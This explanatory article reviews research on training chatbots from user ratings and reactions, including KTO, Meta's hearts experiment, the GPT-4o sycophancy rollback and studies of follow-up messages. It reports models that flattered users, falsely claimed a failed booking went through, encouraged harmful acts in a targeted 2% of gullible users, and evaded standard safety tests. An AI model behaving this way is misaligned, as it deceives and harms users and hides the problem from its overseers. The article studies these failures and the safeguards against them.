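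Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and β sets how quickly the loss levels off. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers the model would give, which the researchers estimate roughly to save time. A good answer's loss therefore falls only if its probability rises by more than this average. The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for an imbalance between good and bad examples. With ten bad examples for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each good example 10 to 15 times as much weight as each bad one.

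Before training, r and z₀ are both 0, so every example has a loss of 0.5 if the weights are 1. Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some training, r is 10 for one answer and z₀ is 2. The loss for that answer is then 0.31 if it had a thumbs-up and 0.69 if it had a thumbs-down.

The curve σ is nearly flat at both ends, so an example far from the reference point has little effect. At r − z₀ = −50, a thumbs-up affects the model about 38 times less than at 0. This helps limit the effect of accidental presses, though it may also limit the effect of correct ratings that are hard to learn from. It is unlikely to help against flattery, which is easy to learn.

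KTO matched or beat a standard comparison-based method in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test it still did better after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. However, they used research datasets and made most of their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by splitting comparisons into a good answer and a bad one. Ratings from a live product may be harder to learn from.

### More hearts, more goodbyes

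Han and colleagues tested their reward model on Meta's real users, whom they assigned at random to one of three versions of the chatbot. All three had learned from separate reward models for helpfulness (with a weight of 0.7) and safety (0.3), but they gave different weights to predicted hearts:

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
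| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The paper's introduction mentions the 28% increase in hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the scores for both fell. The smaller increase of 9.7% is also less certain than its p-value of 0.03 suggests, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may have sent many.

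The chatbot became more cheerful and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even to a user who was typing gibberish. It had learned this from the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tended to give hearts when they were leaving.

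### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public problem with ratings in April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

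The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to the chatbot's memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes an experiment that removed only the ratings, so it is unclear how much of the problem the ratings caused.

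OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test (a comparison of two versions on live users) seemed to like it. These tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, so they were a poor check on a model that had just learned from such ratings, since flattery could improve its results.

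OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, take testers' impressions more seriously, and block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### When a few users reward bad behaviour

Training on approval can also produce behaviour worse than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used repeated rounds of KTO to train a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model had already had safety training, and almost all its behaviour was acceptable at the start.

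In one setting, the chatbot had to book a trip, but its booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool and gave bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users talked about temptations such as drugs or violence and approved of answers that encouraged them, so the chatbot learned to give such answers, sometimes with practical advice.

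Most real people wouldn't reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the second experiment, this time making only 2% of the users reward it. They gave these users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group while treating everyone else properly. A chatbot can give different answers to different people, so it can win approval from the 2% without losing any from the 98%. By contrast, when 50 trainers vote on what a maze-running agent should do, one odd trainer is outvoted. Targeting a few users also makes the problem hard to find. With 2% of users exploitable, the model scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

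The researchers designed the simulated users to approve of harmful answers. The experiment therefore shows what can happen if such users exist, but not how common they are or how consistently they would press the button.

### What people type next

Users who ignore the rating buttons may still reveal what they thought of an answer in their next message, for example by correcting it or rephrasing their question. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 of these follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The model found no explicit feedback in 82% of them, negative feedback in 17% and positive feedback in 1%. By contrast, trainers in a teaching session usually give more praise than punishment.

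How much feedback users give depends on what counts as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled conversations by hand and counted rephrased requests and requests for missing details as negative feedback. In their small sample from WildChat, 30 of 34 users gave feedback in their second message. GPT-4o-mini was poor at detecting feedback. It found 36% of the messages that human labellers had marked as feedback, and only 61% of its flags were correct.

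Even genuine praise can be an unreliable training signal. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused, partly to encourage it to go further. The researchers then used KTO to train models towards answers that received positive feedback and away from those that received negative feedback. One model improved on most tests, while another barely changed on short questions and got worse on harder ones.

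They also tried using the text of the complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each criticised answer, either with the complaint or from the original request alone, and other models learned from the rewrites. Including the complaint improved results on short questions in three of four comparisons, but worsened them on longer, more detailed questions in all four. One possible reason is that complaints often add a wish that wasn't in the request, and a model that learns to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

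Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, got better results by using the complaint to judge each word of the original answer. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and objects. The method shows the model the question again together with the objection, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each word of its old answer. The score for a word is

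log (probability with the later message / probability without it)

If a word's probability drops from 60% to 6%, its score is −2.3, and training makes the model less likely to use that word next time, even before anyone objects. If the later message is about something else, the probabilities should hardly change, so the model learns little from it.

The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from a curated part of WildChat. One model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, though that model got slightly worse at hard maths and coding questions. All the other gains were under three points. The method seems to help models learn from ordinary conversation, but the improvement is usually small.

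### Crediting the right part of a conversation

A user's reaction can also help with credit assignment. An agent that changes a flight booking may send several messages and use several tools before the user replies, and the final result shows only whether the whole attempt succeeded. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses each reply to judge everything the agent did since the user's previous message. A reply scores +1 if the user confirms something or supplies information the agent asked for, −1 if the user objects, asks for clarification or changes their mind, and 0 if it is vague.

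The agent makes several attempts at each task, and the method compares the reaction scores at the same point in each attempt. A +1 therefore earns credit only if some other attempts scored lower at that point. The agent adds half of this credit to the credit for the final result, so the result still matters more overall.

On nine sets of customer-service tasks, this raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for a smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a larger one. Most of the gain came from telecoms tasks, in which users try things on their own phones and report what happened. Results on some retail tasks got worse. In a single-run test with the smaller model, the benefit disappeared when the researchers shifted the reactions by one turn or made them random. This suggests the benefit came from matching each reaction to the right actions.

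The users were again simulated, which made the problem much easier. The program playing the user produced a hidden label with each message for what the user was doing, such as "confirm" or "challenge". Real users provide no such labels, and GPT-4o-mini's poor record at detecting feedback suggests that inferring the labels from users' words would add many errors.

### Asking the user, or watching the conversation

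A company can also measure success without asking the user. *What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) compared three measures of success on a small humanoid robot that gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall. Over 12 days, the robot learned which of six speaking styles to use: slow, normal or fast, each either concise or detailed. It estimated a range of plausible success rates for each style from that style's past successes and failures. Before each conversation, it drew one rate at random from each range and used the style with the highest. It therefore came to favour successful styles while still occasionally trying the others.

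In one condition, a conversation succeeded if the user rated it at least 6 out of 7, a strict threshold that the researchers chose because people's scores tended to be high. In the other two, researchers watched by video and recorded whether the conversation ended with thanks or a goodbye, or whether it lasted at least two turns. Each condition had 467 to 480 conversations:

| Measure of success | Style used most | Style with the highest success rate |
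|---|---|---|
| User's rating | Normal, detailed (50%) | Normal, concise (63%) |
| Ended with thanks or a goodbye | Normal, concise (31%) | Normal, concise (39%) |
| Lasted at least two turns | Slow, concise (42%) | Fast, detailed (60%) |

Many of the differences between styles are small enough to be chance, but the fast, detailed style shows a real conflict between long conversations and polite endings. It was among the best at keeping people talking, yet none of the 17 conversations in the slow or fast detailed styles ended with thanks or a goodbye, compared with 37% in the other styles. The study shows that a robot can learn to talk differently depending on whether its owner rewards satisfaction, a polite ending or a longer chat. It doesn't show whether users or onlookers are better judges of a good conversation, because the observers weren't judging satisfaction.

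### Evidence of what people want, or a target to hit?

The alternative to learning from users is to pay annotators who follow written guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that these annotators may not share users' priorities. They also found that ratings predict whether people come back. New users who gave a heart to ten percentage points more of the messages on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

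Training on users' complaints can even lead a model to favour accuracy over style. Peng, Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on users' reactions in WildChat and tested it on pairs of answers where the worse answer had the more attractive style. It chose the better answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models, though it did worse than most of them on a more general test. With the same amount of data, reward models also did better when the reactions came from ten times as many people.

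The argument against learning from ratings is that a rating records how good an answer seemed at the time. A traveller may give a high rating after being told that a flight is booked, then find out at the airport that it isn't. Repeat use doesn't prove that a chatbot is good for someone either, since flattery might also bring people back.

Both arguments can be right, because ratings become less informative once a model is trained to get them. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in real hearts, but none of those versions had trained directly on hearts. When Meta did train on them, real hearts rose as predicted but the helpfulness score fell, so a heart was no longer such good evidence of a helpful answer. Ratings are therefore safer for comparing models that haven't trained on them than for training models.

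### Which safeguards work?

Giving ratings less weight reduces the side effects but doesn't remove them. At a weight of 0.1, Meta's chatbot lost less helpfulness and the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes, but it still said "bye" almost three times as often as before.

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety training to each round. This did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which made the problem harder to notice. They also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. That often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

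Correcting specific kinds of bad feedback can have a large effect. Peng, Qi and colleagues looked for users who had complained about a justified refusal, and corrected 572 labels in a dataset of about 186,000. With the corrections, their smaller reward model scored a proper refusal higher than a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5%. But it also rated refusals too highly on harmless requests, where it scored the helpful answer higher only 72% of the time, down from 97%. Han and colleagues had tried to filter out similar data with a simple safety classifier but saw little improvement, so they relied on a separate safety reward.

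Developers can also penalize tricks, but only the ones they have noticed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers reduced a model's unnecessary follow-up questions by adding penalties to its helpfulness reward, though that reward didn't come from users' ratings. Han and colleagues suggest a more general remedy that they haven't tested, which is to reward predicted hearts only when the answer also has a high helpfulness score. A chatbot could then still say goodbye to someone who was leaving, but wouldn't be rewarded for saying it to someone who had just asked a question.
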